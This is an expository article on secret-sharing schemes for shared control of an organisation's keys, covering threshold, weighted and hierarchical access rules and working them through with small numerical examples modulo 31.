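# Approval rules beyond simple thresholds: general access structures for shared control of an organisation's keys

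## What is an approval rule over a key, and why is "any m of n" sometimes not enough?

A cryptographic key is a short string of secret data, and anyone who has it can decrypt the files or produce the signatures that depend on it. An organisation that gives such a key to one employee has to trust that employee completely. Many organisations prefer an approval rule over the key, which states which groups of people can use it by acting together. Secret sharing is the part of cryptography that builds such a rule into the key, so that a group outside the rule lacks the data it would need. *Secret-sharing schemes* (Beimel, 2011) defines it as a method by which a dealer distributes shares to parties so that only authorised subsets of them can reconstruct the secret. The dealer is the person or machine that prepares the shares. A share is the piece of secret data that one holder receives, and a holder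 is a person or device that keeps a share of a key or can approve its use.

The simplest approval rule is "any m of n", where n people hold shares of a key and any m of them are enough to use it. This rule treats all n people alike, but organisations often want to distinguish between them, with a rule such as "one security officer plus two executives". Rules like that require a more general theory.

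### Loss, theft and misuse

The original reason for splitting a key was backup. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, notes that a key is most secure in a single well-guarded location, but that this is also very unreliable, because one computer breakdown, sudden death or act of sabotage can put the key out of reach. Keeping copies in several places solves that problem, but a thief then needs to reach only one of them. Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983), in *On Secret Sharing Systems*, describe the opposite arrangement, in which the owner fills all but one of n safe deposit boxes with random numbers and puts the sum of the key and those numbers in the last box. A thief then needs the contents of every box, but so does the owner, and the loss of any one box destroys the key.

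An m-of-n scheme falls between these extremes. With three of five, the owner can lose two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who copies two of the remaining three learns nothing about the key.

Shamir's second reason is closer to everyday approval. A company signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy. Requiring all of them to take part in every signature is safe but inconvenient, and any one of them can stop the company from signing cheques. If any three executives can sign together, a dishonest one needs at least two accomplices to forge a cheque. Counting signatories is enough here because they are all executives.

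### Shamir's m-of-n scheme

Shamir introduces the problem with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens if and only if six or more of them are present. The smallest solution takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Every group of five must be unable to open some lock, which any sixth scientist must be able to open. Two different groups of five cannot share that lock, because together they have at least six members and still could not open the cabinet. Each group therefore needs its own lock, and there are 462 ways to choose five scientists from eleven.

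Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. Suppose a 3-of-5 scheme protects the secret 17, and all arithmetic is modulo 31, so only the remainder after division by 31 is kept. The dealer chooses a polynomial of degree two whose constant term is the secret and whose other two coefficients are random, for instance q(x) = 17 + 5x + 3x². The shares are its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 25, 8, 28, 23 and 24. Just as two points determine a straight line, three points determine a polynomial of degree two, so any three holders can work out q and find the secret, its value at zero. This is called interpolation. In practice, the holders can multiply each share by a number that depends only on which points are present, then add the results. The multiplier for the holder at point i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other points j. For points 1, 2 and 3 the multipliers are 3, −3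 and 1, so the sum is 3 × 25 − 3 × 8 + 1 × 28 = 79, which leaves the remainder 17.

Two holders learn nothing about the secret by pooling their shares. Suppose the first two have shares 25 and 8 and test whether the secret could be 0. The polynomial 15x + 10x² equals 25 at x = 1 and 70 at x = 2, which is 8 modulo 31, so 0 fits both shares. Every other number from 0 to 30 also fits, each with exactly one polynomial. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 31 candidates remain equally likely. A real system uses a prime far larger than 31, so that guessing the secret is hopeless.

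A scheme is perfect if an unauthorised group of holders learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power it has. Tassa, in *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, states this in the notation of information theory. Write H(S) for the uncertainty about the secret S, and H(S | shares) for the uncertainty that remains after a group pools its shares. H(S | shares) must be 0 for every authorised group and H(S) for every other group. A perfect scheme is ideal if every share is also only as large as the secret. Shamir's scheme is ideal, since the secret and the shares in the example are all numbers between 0 and 30.

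### Why the key and not the file

Karnin and colleagues prove that in a perfect scheme a share cannot be smaller than the secret. In the example, the first two holders face 31 equally likely secrets. The third holder's share narrows these to one, so it must have at least 31 possible values. The same argument works for any holder whose share ever lets a group recover the secret when it otherwise could not.

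Under an ordinary perfect scheme, each share is as large as the secret. This hardly matters for a key, since Karnin and colleagues put most keys of their day at between 50 and 1,000 bits, but it matters a great deal for a large file. Krawczyk's *Secret Sharing Made Short* gives the example of five servers that guard a confidential database, any three of which can recover it. Each server stores as much data as the whole database, an overhead of 400 per cent. Similarly, sharing a one-terabyte file directly among five people takes five terabytes in total, whereas five shares of a 256-bit key take 160 bytes.

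So the organisation encrypts the file and splits the key. As Shamir noted, encrypting the key instead of splitting it would only leave another key to protect. In practice there are usually two keys. One encrypts the large file, such as a customer database or the weights (trained parameters) of an AI model. The other, a short key called the key-encryption key, encrypts the first and is split among the holders. The encrypted file and the encrypted file key can then be kept in ordinary storage, since neither is of use without the key-encryption key. The organisation can also replace the key-encryption key by re-encrypting only the file key, which is a few dozen bytes, instead of the whole file.

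The shares of the key are perfectly secret, but the file is now only as safe as the cipher, which an attacker with enough computing power could in principle break. Krawczyk does not regard this as a practical limitation, because most working versions of perfect schemes have the same weakness, since dealers encrypt the shares to deliver them or use a pseudorandom generator to produce them. His own construction also divides the encrypted file among the servers, so that each keeps a third of it plus a short key share, and the overhead falls from 400 to 66 per cent. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) illustrates the same construction with three participants, any two of whom can recover a secret of 512 symbols. With perfect sharing, each participant stores 512 symbols. Encrypting the secret under a key of 128 symbols, halving the result and sharing only the key reduces this to 384 by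 Krawczyk's formula. An organisation concerned with approval rather than storage can keep the encrypted file in one piece.

### Five holders and two rules

In a hypothetical company, the five holders are two security officers, S1 and S2, and three executives, E1, E2 and E3. The company's board is considering two rules for the key-encryption key.

- **Rule R:** at least one officer and at least two executives.
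- **Rule H:** any three people, at least one of them an officer.

The access structure of a rule is the complete list of groups of holders that the rule allows to use the key. Each group on the list is an authorised set, and an authorised set is minimal if removing any member leaves a group that is not authorised. S1, E1 and E2 form a minimal authorised set under both rules. S1, E1, E2 and E3 form an authorised set that is not minimal, because the group would still be authorised without E3.

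Five people can form ten different groups of three, and Rule R, Rule H and a plain 3-of-5 rule differ only in which of these groups they accept.

| Group of three | Rule R | Rule H | Any 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1, E2 | yes | yes | yes |
| S1, E1, E3 | yes | yes | yes |
| S1, E2, E3 | yes | yes | yes |
| S2, E1, E2 | yes | yes | yes |
| S2, E1, E3 | yes | yes | yes |
| S2, E2, E3 | yes | yes | yes |
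| S1, S2, E1 | no | yes | yes |
| S1, S2, E2 | no | yes | yes |
| S1, S2, E3 | no | yes | yes |
| E1, E2, E3 | no | no | yes |
| **Minimal authorised sets** | **6** | **9** | **10** |

No single person and no pair satisfies any of the three rules, and every group of four or five satisfies all of them.

The two rules are easy to confuse, but they give different results for the group S1, S2 and E1. The group satisfies Rule H because it has three people, including an officer, but it fails Rule R because it has only one executive. Rule H lets a second officer stand in for a missing executive, which makes sense if the company trusts its officers at least as much as its executives for every purpose. Rule R makes sense if the two groups vouch for different things, such as officers for security and executives for the business decision, so that officers cannot replace executives. A board that writes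 "three approvals including security" into its policy has chosen Rule H, perhaps without realising it.

Both rules are monotone, which means that adding people to an authorised set never makes it unauthorised. The minimal authorised sets therefore describe a rule completely, since every other authorised set is a minimal one with extra people in it. Secret sharing requires this property. If three people can compute the key from their shares, they can still compute it when a fourth joins them, even if the fourth objects. A rule under which one person's objection cancels the others' approval is not monotone, so secret sharing cannot enforce it. *Two-Stage Secret Sharing* (Murata and Shibata, 2026) restates the theorem that secret sharing can realise every monotone rule.

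### What a headcount misses

Suppose the company ignores the distinction and gives the five holders the shares from the worked example, with S1 and S2 at points 1 and 2 and the executives at points 3, 4 and 5. The executives meet without an officer. Their shares are 28, 23 and 24, and the multipliers for their points are 10, −15 and 6. They compute 280 − 345 + 144 = 79, take the remainder, and get the secret, 17. Both rules forbid this group. The company can write in its policy that an officer must attend, but the shares don't enforce that requirement, because the three executives already hold everything they need to recover the secret.

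No other choice of m repairs the scheme. If m is three or less, the three executives can use the key by themselves. If m is four or five, S1, E1 and E2 cannot use it, although both rules admit them. A four-of-five threshold never admits a group it shouldn't, since any four of these people include an officer and two executives. A company could use it if it were willing to find a fourth person every time and to lose access whenever two of the five were away. That is workable for a key used once a year, but a poor choice for one used every week.

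Tassa gives the example of a bank that requires three employees, at least one of them a department manager, to open the vault. This is Rule H with managers in place of officers. He also mentions key escrow, where an owner deposits a key with agents for emergencies. The owner of some private files might insist that family members be among the agents who open them. The closest precedent for Rule R is a treaty that Simmons (1990) imagines in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*. Two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American team must all agree before a controlled action can go ahead, and extra members of one team cannot make up for missing members of the other. Rule R has the same form, but requires one officer and two executives.

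### Where the subject came from

Shamir and George Blakley independently proposed secret sharing in 1979. In Blakley's geometric version, each share describes a hyperplane (a flat plane in three dimensions), and the secret is the point where the hyperplanes meet. Karnin and colleagues later gave a matrix-based method that includes Shamir's polynomials as a special case and can also be read as a version of Blakley's without the element of chance.

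In 1987, Ito, Saito and Nishizeki moved from headcounts to arbitrary rules by starting with a list of authorised groups. Tassa credits them as the first to study general access structures. A year later, at CRYPTO '88, Simmons approached the same question from practice. He worked at Sandia National Laboratories under a contract with the US Department of Energy, and his model of shared control was the two-man rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody can gain access alone. Simmons regarded m-of-n schemes as a natural generalisation of that rule and a solved problem, but he argued that real applications demanded considerably more. He listed eight further capabilities, beginning with rules that require agreement from several separate groups and rules that recognise rank.

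## Can unequal authority be expressed by giving some people more shares?

Shamir's paper already includes a way to give some people more authority than others. In its example, a company requires three values of the polynomial to sign a cheque, and it gives the president three values, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can then sign alone. A vice-president needs another vice-president or an executive, and it takes three executives to sign without a senior colleague.

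Using the earlier polynomial q(x) = 17 + 5x + 3x² modulo 31, the president could hold the values at points 1, 2 and 3. A vice-president could hold the values at points 4 and 5, which are 23 and 24, and an executive could hold the value at point 6, which is 0. When the vice-president and the executive combine their shares, the multipliers for their three points are 15, −24 and 10. They compute 15 × 23 − 24 × 24 + 10 × 0 = −231, which is 17 modulo 31.

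Shamir called this arrangement hierarchical, but it is now usually called a weighted threshold rule. Each holder has a voting weight, and a group can use the key once its members' weights add up to at least a fixed total. The dealer runs an ordinary m-of-n scheme, sets m to the required total and gives each holder as many shares as their voting weight. The scheme is still perfect, because a group that falls short of the total has too few shares to learn anything about the key.

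Under such a rule, votes are interchangeable. Three executives can always replace the president, whether or not the company wants them to.

### Rule R has no voting weights

Suppose the company has voting weights for Rule R (at least one officer and at least two executives), with a required total of T. The groups {S1, E1, E2} and {S2, E1, E3} both satisfy the rule, so each has a total weight of at least T, and their combined weight is at least 2T. This combined weight counts E1 twice and S1, S2, E2 and E3 once each.

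The same people, with E1 again counted twice, also make up the groups {S1, S2, E1} and {E1, E2, E3}. The combined voting weight of these two groups is therefore also at least 2T, so at least one of them must reach T. But Rule R forbids both, since the first has only one executive and the second has no officer. No voting weights can therefore implement Rule R, even if they are fractions or differ between the two officers.

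Any weighted rule that allows every group allowed by Rule R therefore also allows a group that Rule R forbids. The company could accept two officers with one executive, in which case it might as well adopt Rule H, or it could accept three executives without an officer. If it accepts neither, it has to reject some group that Rule R allows, as the four-of-five threshold does.

### Rule H works until a fourth executive joins

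Rule H (any three people, at least one of them an officer) can be expressed with voting weights if each officer has 3 votes, each executive has 2 and approval requires 7. An officer and two executives have 7 votes, and two officers and an executive have 8. Three executives or two officers have only 6.

An officer must have more voting weight than one executive; otherwise, three executives could approve anything that an officer and two executives can. An officer must also have less weight than two executives; otherwise, two officers could approve the same things. If all officers have the same weight and all executives have the same weight, the smallest whole numbers that satisfy both conditions are 3 for an officer and 2 for an executive.

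Suppose the company appoints a fourth executive, E4, and gives her two shares like the others. The four executives together hold eight shares and can use the key without an officer. Giving her only one share does not help. The four executives would still have enough with seven shares, while S1, E1 and E4 would hold six and could not use the key even though Rule H allows them to.

Changing everyone's voting weights does not help either. The groups {S1, E1, E2} and {S2, E3, E4} both satisfy Rule H, so each has a weight of at least T, and together they have at least 2T. The same six people can be split into {S1, S2} and {E1, E2, E3, E4}, so at least one of these groups must also reach T. Rule H forbids both, because the first has only two people and the second has no officer. After one appointment, then, no weighted threshold can express the same rule. A company that relies on voting weights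 therefore has to recheck them whenever it adds a holder, and may find that no weights work.

### What the extra shares cost

For the original board of five, the extra storage is negligible. Rule H takes 12 shares, so with a 256-bit key each officer stores 96 bytes and each executive stores 64. The total is 384 bytes, compared with 160 for a plain threshold scheme.

Participants have more work to do when voting weights come from money or reputation. Garg, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Cryptography with Weights*, give the example of blockchains where participants vote in proportion to the funds they have deposited. A participant with voting weight w does w times as much work as one with a single share. Sometimes the weights are easy to reduce. For example, weights of 300 and 200 with a total of 700 give the same rule as weights of 3 and 2 with a total of 7. But Garg and colleagues think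 a general method for finding much smaller weights for the same rule would be extremely hard to develop, if it is possible at all.

Rounding is easier if the organisation doesn't need an exact threshold. Benhamouda, Halevi and Stambler (2023), in *Weighted Secret Sharing from Wiretap Channels*, consider ramp schemes, which have two thresholds. Groups above the upper threshold must be able to recover the secret, groups below the lower one must learn nothing about it, and there is no guarantee either way for groups in between.

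Suppose five owners have a million votes between them, and two-thirds of the votes must be enough for approval but half must not be. The method of Benhamouda and colleagues scales the million votes down to 256 and rounds each owner's result up. A group with at most half the votes then has fewer than 133 shares, because rounding adds less than one share per owner. A group with two-thirds has at least 171. An ordinary threshold of 150 separates them, and the dealer issues at most 260 shares instead of a million. For a group with 58 per cent of the votes, rounding may determine whether it reaches the threshold. In general, the number of shares depends on the number of holders and the width of the gap, not on the total number of votes.

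### Remainders instead of points

Garg and colleagues use the Chinese Remainder Theorem to reduce the overhead in a different way. Take several moduli, no two of which have a common factor, and a number smaller than their product. Under the theorem, the remainders that the number leaves on division by each modulus determine it uniquely. Maurice Mignotte, and separately Charles Asmuth and John Bloom, had built unweighted secret sharing on this theorem in the early 1980s.

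The dealer turns the secret into a larger number, the lifted secret, by adding a random multiple of 31. With the secret 17 and the random multiplier 100, the lifted secret is 17 + 100 × 31 = 3,117. Each holder has a public modulus, and their share is the remainder when the lifted secret is divided by that modulus. A holder with a higher voting weight gets a longer modulus. At two bits per vote, Rule H gives officers six-bit shares and executives four-bit shares.

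| Holder | Voting weight | Modulus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 3 | 61 | 6 |
| S2 | 3 | 59 | 49 |
| E1 | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| E2 | 2 | 15 | 12 |
| E3 | 2 | 13 | 10 |

S1, E1 and E2 look for the only number below 61 × 16 × 15 = 14,640 that leaves remainders of 6, 13 and 12 when divided by 61, 16 and 15 respectively. It is 3,117, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 31. For this to work for every authorised set, the dealer must keep the lifted secret below the smallest product of any such set's moduli. That product is 59 × 15 × 13 = 11,505, so the random multiplier can be at most 370.

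Moduli this short do not protect the secret. Officers S1 and S2, whom Rule H excludes, can together work out the lifted secret modulo 61 × 59 = 3,599. Within the permitted range, the lifted secret must be 3,117, 6,716 or 10,315, which reduces the 31 candidates for the secret to three: 17, 20 and 23.

Longer moduli solve this, and their length depends on the gap between the two thresholds. Let t be the privacy threshold, the highest total at which a group must learn nothing, and T the reconstruction threshold, the lowest total at which it must recover the secret. Garg and colleagues allow a leak of about 2 to the power −λ, where λ is the security parameter, and assume the secret is about λ bits long.

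If each vote carries one bit, an unauthorised group knows at most t bits of information about the lifted secret. The random multiplier needs about t + λ bits to hide the rest. Multiplying it by a modulus as long as the secret adds another λ bits, so the lifted secret has about t + 2λ bits. An authorised group with T bits can recover it only if T is at least that length, so the gap T − t must exceed 2λ by a small constant. If the gap is too small, the dealer can multiply every voting weight by a number c that makes c(T − t) large enough, but a holder with voting weight w then stores c × w bits.

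Rule H has a sharp threshold, with T = 7 and t = 6, so the gap is one vote and c must exceed 2λ. An officer's share is therefore longer than 6λ bits, whereas three ordinary shares of a λ-bit key take 3λ. For a 256-bit key with λ = 256, that means at least 1,536 bits instead of 768. Even if the company accepts a leak of 2 to the power −128, the officer's share takes 1,152 bits. The scheme saves space only when the gap is wider than two votes. Writing the voting weights as 300 and 200 doesn't help, because the company could reduce them to 3 and 2 before issuing ordinary shares.

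Shares do get smaller when the electorate is large and the gap is wide. Garg and colleagues suggest a system in which attackers control at most a third of the votes and at least half are present when the holders need the key. The gap between the two is then a sixth of the total. With λ = 128, a little over 1,536 votes are enough to reduce shares to one bit per vote, compared with 128 bits for ordinary shares. However, privacy is no longer perfect, and the extra reduction modulo 31 at the end complicates joint signing and decryption.

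In a second construction by Benhamouda and colleagues, the size of a share does not depend on the voting weights. The dealer encodes the secret, adds random noise and publishes the result, then gives each holder a part of the noise, which is stronger for holders with more votes. A group with enough votes can subtract most of the noise and correct the remaining errors. But for a gap of one-sixth and λ = 128, their security proof requires shares of more than two million bits. Rounding the votes of five owners, as above, gives each owner at most 260 shares of 128 bits, or about 33,000 bits.

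### Checking the dealer

Garg and colleagues assume an honest dealer. A dishonest or careless one could give the holders remainders of different numbers, and they might not find out until they needed the key. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025) lets the holders check their shares on receipt. The dealer publishes commitments, which fix the secret and the shares without revealing them, and a proof that every share is the correct remainder. Such commitments work modulo a large prime, where a cheating dealer can always find a quotient that makes a false remainder fit, so the proof also shows that the quotient is small enough for the division to hold in ordinary whole numbers. The scheme uses standard elliptic curves and needs no trusted setup (a preparatory step that someone must carry out honestly).

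Shehata and colleagues estimate the traffic for Ethereum, a blockchain with very unequal deposits, if its participants shared a signing key. They assume 365 holders, the smallest with 0.02 per cent of the deposits. With ordinary shares, the dealer would issue 4,110. Paul Feldman's standard method of verification would then broadcast 219,200 bytes and send 131,520 privately, while the new scheme would broadcast 12,640 bytes and send 28,528 privately. The new scheme also reduces the need for rounding, which ordinary shares require when, for example, one share stands for 0.02 per cent and a holder with 0.05 per cent is due two and a half.

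Shehata and colleagues also claim a hundredfold improvement on Ethereum's current design, which broadcasts 1,344,000 bytes of signatures. That comparison is looser, since it sets signing traffic against key-distribution traffic. Speed is a more serious problem. The dealer's proof took over five minutes for four holders, and they expect it to take hours for Ethereum. They conclude that it is too slow for practical use yet, though they had not optimised their code.

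The five-person board has no reason to wait for a faster version. The curve used for these estimates limits a modulus to about 127 bits, so the company would have to split each officer's 1,536 bits among 13 virtual holders. Feldman's method needs a broadcast of only 608 bytes for the 12 ordinary shares of Rule H.

### Costs that do not depend on voting weight

*Weighted Cryptography with Weight-Independent Complexity*, a 2026 preprint by Goel, Sasmal and Wang, presents a scheme whose complexity does not depend on the voting weights. Amos Beimel and Enav Weinreb described a scheme with this property in 2005, but Garg and colleagues point out that its shares lose the algebraic structure of the secret, which makes them hard to use for joint signing or decryption. The 2026 scheme keeps enough of that structure for holders to add shares of two secrets and obtain shares of the sum.

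Its security is computational, meaning it depends on a problem that attackers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Goel and colleagues give one version based on the difficulty of recognising certain powers modulo the square of a large composite number (the Decisional Composite Residuosity assumption) and another based on the difficulty of solving linear equations with small random errors (Learning With Errors). Their systems for joint computation, decryption and signing all require a trusted setup. The decryption and signing systems are secure only against semi-honest participants, who follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, so a company that splits its key because an executive might cheat cannot rely on them.

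The construction also covers any rule that a reasonably small circuit of AND and OR gates can express. Such rules include Rule R and the four-executive case of Rule H, although neither has voting weights.

*Beyond the Linear Barrier* (Francati, Giammusso and Venturi, 2026), another preprint with computational security, studies evolving weighted thresholds, where new holders can keep joining. Share size grows only as a power of a logarithm. This could suit a blockchain with a growing list of participants, but it does not work for Rule H, because no voting weights exist for the dealer to use once the fourth executive joins.

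## How can a rule insist that senior people take part?

A hierarchical rule ranks the holders in levels. A senior holder can take the place of a junior one, but not the reverse. Rule H (any three people, at least one of them an officer) is therefore hierarchical, and Rule R is not.

### Any level or every level

Simmons's example of a hierarchical rule is a bank that lets any two vice-presidents, or any three senior tellers, authorise an electronic transfer. One vice-president and two tellers should also be enough, since a vice-president can do whatever a teller can. A group therefore qualifies if it meets the threshold for at least one level, counting anyone ranked above that level, so three tellers can authorise a transfer without a vice-president.

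Tassa studied the stricter kind, in which a group must reach the threshold of every level. If the thresholds are k₀, k₁ and so on from the top, the group needs at least k₀ people from the highest level, at least k₁ from the top two levels combined, and so on. Rule H has k₀ = 1 and k₁ = 3, and no rule of Simmons's kind is equivalent to it.

The two kinds of rule are duals, meaning that the groups able to block a rule of one kind are the groups able to satisfy a corresponding rule of the other. A group can block Rule H by staying away if the remaining holders cannot satisfy it. Among the five holders, that takes either both officers or any three people, which is exactly Simmons's bank rule with officers as vice-presidents and executives as tellers. Tassa uses duality to show that an ideal scheme exists for one kind of rule whenever one exists for the other.

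### Splitting the key twice

The dealer can enforce Rule H with tools already described. The dealer splits the secret, 17, into a random number, say 5, and the remainder, 12. Each officer gets a copy of the 5, and all five holders get shares of the 12 under an ordinary 3-of-5 scheme. Three executives can recover the 12, but they learn nothing about the secret because the other part was random. Any three holders who include an officer can recover both parts and add them.

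Officers hold two numbers each and executives hold one each, making seven in total. For a 256-bit key, these numbers take up 224 bytes, compared with 384 for the voting weights that express the same rule. The scheme is perfect, but it is not ideal because an officer's share is twice as long as the key. With more ranks, the most senior holders would need one number for every level.

### Values for officers, slopes for executives

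Tassa's scheme gives each holder a single number. As in Shamir's scheme, the dealer hides the secret in the constant term of a random polynomial whose degree is one less than the number of people required. For Rule H the degree is two, and the polynomial could be P(x) = 17 + 4x + 3x², modulo 31. Each holder also has a public identity, which is a nonzero number.

Each officer receives the value of P at their identity, and each executive receives the value at theirs of its derivative, P′, which measures the slope of the curve. Differentiating a polynomial means multiplying each coefficient by the exponent of x and then lowering that exponent by one, which gives P′(x) = 4 + 6x. The same rule works modulo 31, even though the values of P no longer form a curve.

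| Holder | Identity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | P(1) = 24 |
| S2 | 2 | P(2) = 6 |
| E1 | 3 | P′(3) = 22 |
| E2 | 4 | P′(4) = 28 |
| E3 | 5 | P′(5) = 3 |

When S1, E1 and E2 meet, they write the unknown polynomial as a + bx + cx², with derivative b + 2cx. The executives' shares give b + 6c = 22 and b + 8c = 28, so c is 3 and b is 4. The officer's share gives a + b + c = 24, so a is 17. They can also find a in one step with fixed multipliers, as in Shamir's scheme. The multipliers for these three identities are 1, 12 and 18, and 1 × 24 + 12 × 22 + 18 × 28 = 792, which is 17 modulo 31.

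S1, S2 and E1 together have two values and one slope. Subtracting S1's equation from S2's gives b + 3c = 6 − 24 = −18, which is 13 modulo 31. E1's share gives b + 6c = 22. Subtracting the first result from the second gives 3c = 9, so c is again 3, b is 4 and a is 17.

The three executives have the equations b + 6c = 22, b + 8c = 28 and b + 10c = 3. Any two of these equations determine b and c, so the third adds nothing. None of them contains the secret, a, because differentiating a polynomial removes its constant term. All 31 polynomials a + 4x + 3x², one for each possible secret, would have given the executives the same shares.

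A fourth executive, E4, would have the same problem, however many colleagues were with her. No voting weights could express Rule H once she joined. In this scheme, the dealer gives her identity 6 and the share P′(6) = 9, and nobody else's share changes.

The scheme extends to higher thresholds and more levels. If a rule required two officers instead of one, executives would receive the second derivative, which removes the constant term and the coefficient of x. Only officers could then supply the two missing equations. In general, each level receives the derivative whose order equals the threshold of the level above. In Tassa's example, a rule requires seven people, including at least four from the top two levels and at least two from the top level. The top level gets values of a polynomial of degree six, the middle level gets values of its second derivative, and the lowest level gets values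 of its fourth derivative.

For Simmons's kind of rule, Tassa makes the secret the polynomial's leading coefficient instead of its constant term. To share 17 under the rule "two officers or any three people", the dealer could use 3 + 4x + 17x² modulo 31 and give slopes to the officers and values to the executives. The slopes at 1 and 2 are 7 and 10. Their difference, 3, is twice the leading coefficient modulo 31. The secret is therefore 17, since 2 × 17 = 34, which equals 3 modulo 31. Two officers are enough because their slopes don't depend on the constant term. Three executives have three values of the quadratic, which are enough to find all its coefficients.

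Simmons's own construction for such rules was geometric and gave junior holders several numbers each. Ernest Brickell later found ideal schemes, but the first could require the dealer to check exponentially many combinations of holders.

### Two ways to choose the wrong identities

Recovering a polynomial from a mixture of values and derivatives is called Birkhoff interpolation. It is less dependable than the interpolation in Shamir's scheme, which works for any distinct points. With Birkhoff interpolation, an unlucky choice of identities can prevent an authorised set from recovering the key or allow an unauthorised set to recover it.

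For Rule H, both problems arise because the slope of a quadratic halfway between two points equals the slope of the straight line joining them. This also holds modulo 31, although the halfway point may not lie between the other two. For example, the point halfway between 1 and 2 is 17, because 2 × 17 = 34, which is the same as 1 + 2 modulo 31.

An executive with identity 17 would receive P′(17) = 4 + 6 × 17 = 106, which is 13 modulo 31. But S1 and S2, at identities 1 and 2, can calculate this number by subtracting their shares, since 6 − 24 is also 13. Together, the three have only two independent equations for three unknowns, and every secret from 0 to 30 is still possible. Rule H authorises this group, but its members cannot recover the key.

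The opposite failure occurs when an executive's identity is halfway between zero and an officer's. For example, an officer with identity 2 has the share P(2) = 6, and an executive with identity 1 has the share P′(1) = 10. The executive's share is the slope of the line from the secret, at zero, to the officer's point. The two can therefore calculate the secret as 6 − 2 × 10 = −14, or 17 modulo 31, even though recovering the key was supposed to require three people.

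The company would discover the lockout only when that particular group needed the key, and might never discover the leak. Splitting the key twice avoids both problems because it relies only on ordinary interpolation and addition. For five holders, this may well justify an extra 64 bytes.

### How to choose safe identities

For a rule with Rule H's thresholds, the full condition is that 2w must not equal v₁ + v₂ modulo the prime. Here w is any executive's identity, and v₁ and v₂ are either two officers' identities or one officer's identity and zero.

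Tassa gets the zero by adding an imaginary officer with identity 0, whose share would be P(0), the secret itself. A real group may need this officer to become authorised. If the enlarged group then has enough independent equations to find the polynomial, the imaginary officer's share must be independent of the real ones, so the real group knows nothing about the secret. A single test, applied to every minimal authorised set with and without the imaginary officer, therefore covers both kinds of failure.

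In the example, the possible sums are 1, 2 and 3, and doubling the executives' identities gives 6, 8 and 10. The dealer can compare all nine pairs by hand.

One of Tassa's two general methods numbers the holders by rank, starting with the officers. In ordinary arithmetic, the point halfway between two officers, or between an officer and zero, is then lower than any executive's identity. The method can fail only if 2w is large enough to wrap around the prime q. Requiring 2N < q, where N is the highest identity, prevents this.

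Modulo 31, identities up to 15 are safe. In this example 16 is not, because an executive with that identity would hold the share 7, and S1 could subtract it from 24 to get 17.

The identities must also stay in order when the company appoints new officers. If it appoints a third officer, S3, and gives her the next free identity, 6, her share is P(6) = 25. She and E1 can then recover the secret by themselves, since 25 − 6 × 22 = −107, which is 17 modulo 31. But S2, S3 and E2 cannot recover it together, because E2's identity, 4, is halfway between S2's and S3's, 2 and 6. Tassa therefore suggests leaving gaps between the levels when the dealer first assigns identities.

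When more than three people must act, the proof needs a stronger result about derivatives, which Kendall Atkinson and Ambikeshwar Sharma derived from Rolle's theorem. It guarantees that ordered identities work over the real numbers, but Rolle's theorem has no equivalent in modular arithmetic. Tassa's solution is to make the prime so large that the relevant determinant, a whole number that is not zero, cannot be a multiple of it. If k people must act, it is enough that

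2^(2−k) × (k−1)^((k−1)/2) × (k−1)! × N^((k−1)(k−2)/2) < q.

For k = 3 this condition reduces to 2N < q, but it gets stricter quickly as k grows. With a 128-bit prime, the highest permitted identity is 1,234,795 when five people must act, 3,637 for six, 200 for seven and only 38 for eight. With a 256-bit prime, the limit for eight people is more than 2,600, which is ample for a company.

The other method is to choose the identities at random. Tassa proves that a given group then fails, in either direction, with a probability of at most

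(k−1)(k−2) / (2(q−k)).

For Rule H this bound is 1/(q − 3). Modulo 31 that is one in 28, which is far too high. For a 256-bit prime it is about the same as the chance of guessing the key on the first try. To cover every group at once, the dealer multiplies the bound by the number of possible groups of k, including those with the imaginary officer. Five holders and the imaginary officer form 20 groups of three, so with a 256-bit prime the risk remains negligible.

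Tassa also suggests that the dealer pick identities at random, one at a time, test every minimal authorised set that each new holder completes, and pick again if any set fails. Tassa considers this feasible for up to about 30 holders, so a company with five can check its identities rather than rely on chance.

### Lines instead of slopes

*Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation* (Tassa and Dyn, 2009) produces the same hierarchy without derivatives. It uses a polynomial in two variables, x and y, and assigns each level to a line in the plane. Each holder receives the polynomial's value at a point on their level's line.

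For Rule H, the dealer draws three lines, no two parallel and not all through the same point, and chooses a random polynomial of degree two, which has six coefficients. The key is the sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by a random public number. The officers' points are on the first line and the executives' points on the third. The dealer also publishes the polynomial's values at two points on the second line and one further point on the third.

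Along any one line, the polynomial behaves like an ordinary quadratic, so three values determine it there. When S1, E1 and E2 meet, they work through the lines in reverse:

1. On the third line they have two executives' values and one published value. They can therefore work out the polynomial along the whole line, including where it crosses the other two.
2. On the second line they have two published values and the crossing they have just calculated.
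3. On the first line they have the officer's value and two crossings.

The polynomial's values along all three lines determine its six coefficients, and so the key. Three executives can complete the first two steps, but on the first line they have only the two crossings. This leaves them one equation short, so the key stays hidden unless the public multipliers are unlucky, which happens with probability at most 1/q.

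S1, S2 and E1 together have two values on each line, so they cannot work line by line and must solve all six equations at once. This fails if all six points lie on a single curve of degree two, because a polynomial that is zero along that curve could be added to the dealer's without changing any of the six values. The dealer still has to choose the points to avoid this.

Tassa and Dyn show that their method works when q is greater than the sum of j^(j+2) for j from 3 to k. The sum is 243 when three people must act, so the guarantee does not cover the worked example modulo 31. They consider this bound a significant improvement because it does not depend on the number of holders. The corresponding bound for random identities in the earlier scheme rises from 23 for five holders to 289 for twelve.

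However, their proof considers one randomly chosen group at a time. A dealer who wants a guarantee for every group has to add up the failure probabilities, so the bound depends on the number of holders again. For a 256-bit key this makes no practical difference, since either bound is tiny compared with the prime.

Tassa and Dyn note that the dealer can choose the polynomial so that all the published values are zero, and then only the points need to be published.

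### Binary fields

Software often replaces arithmetic modulo a prime with arithmetic in a binary field, a number system whose elements are strings of bits. Addition in this field is XOR, a very fast bit-by-bit comparison of two strings. Adding any element to itself gives zero, so the field has characteristic 2, meaning that 2 equals 0 in it.

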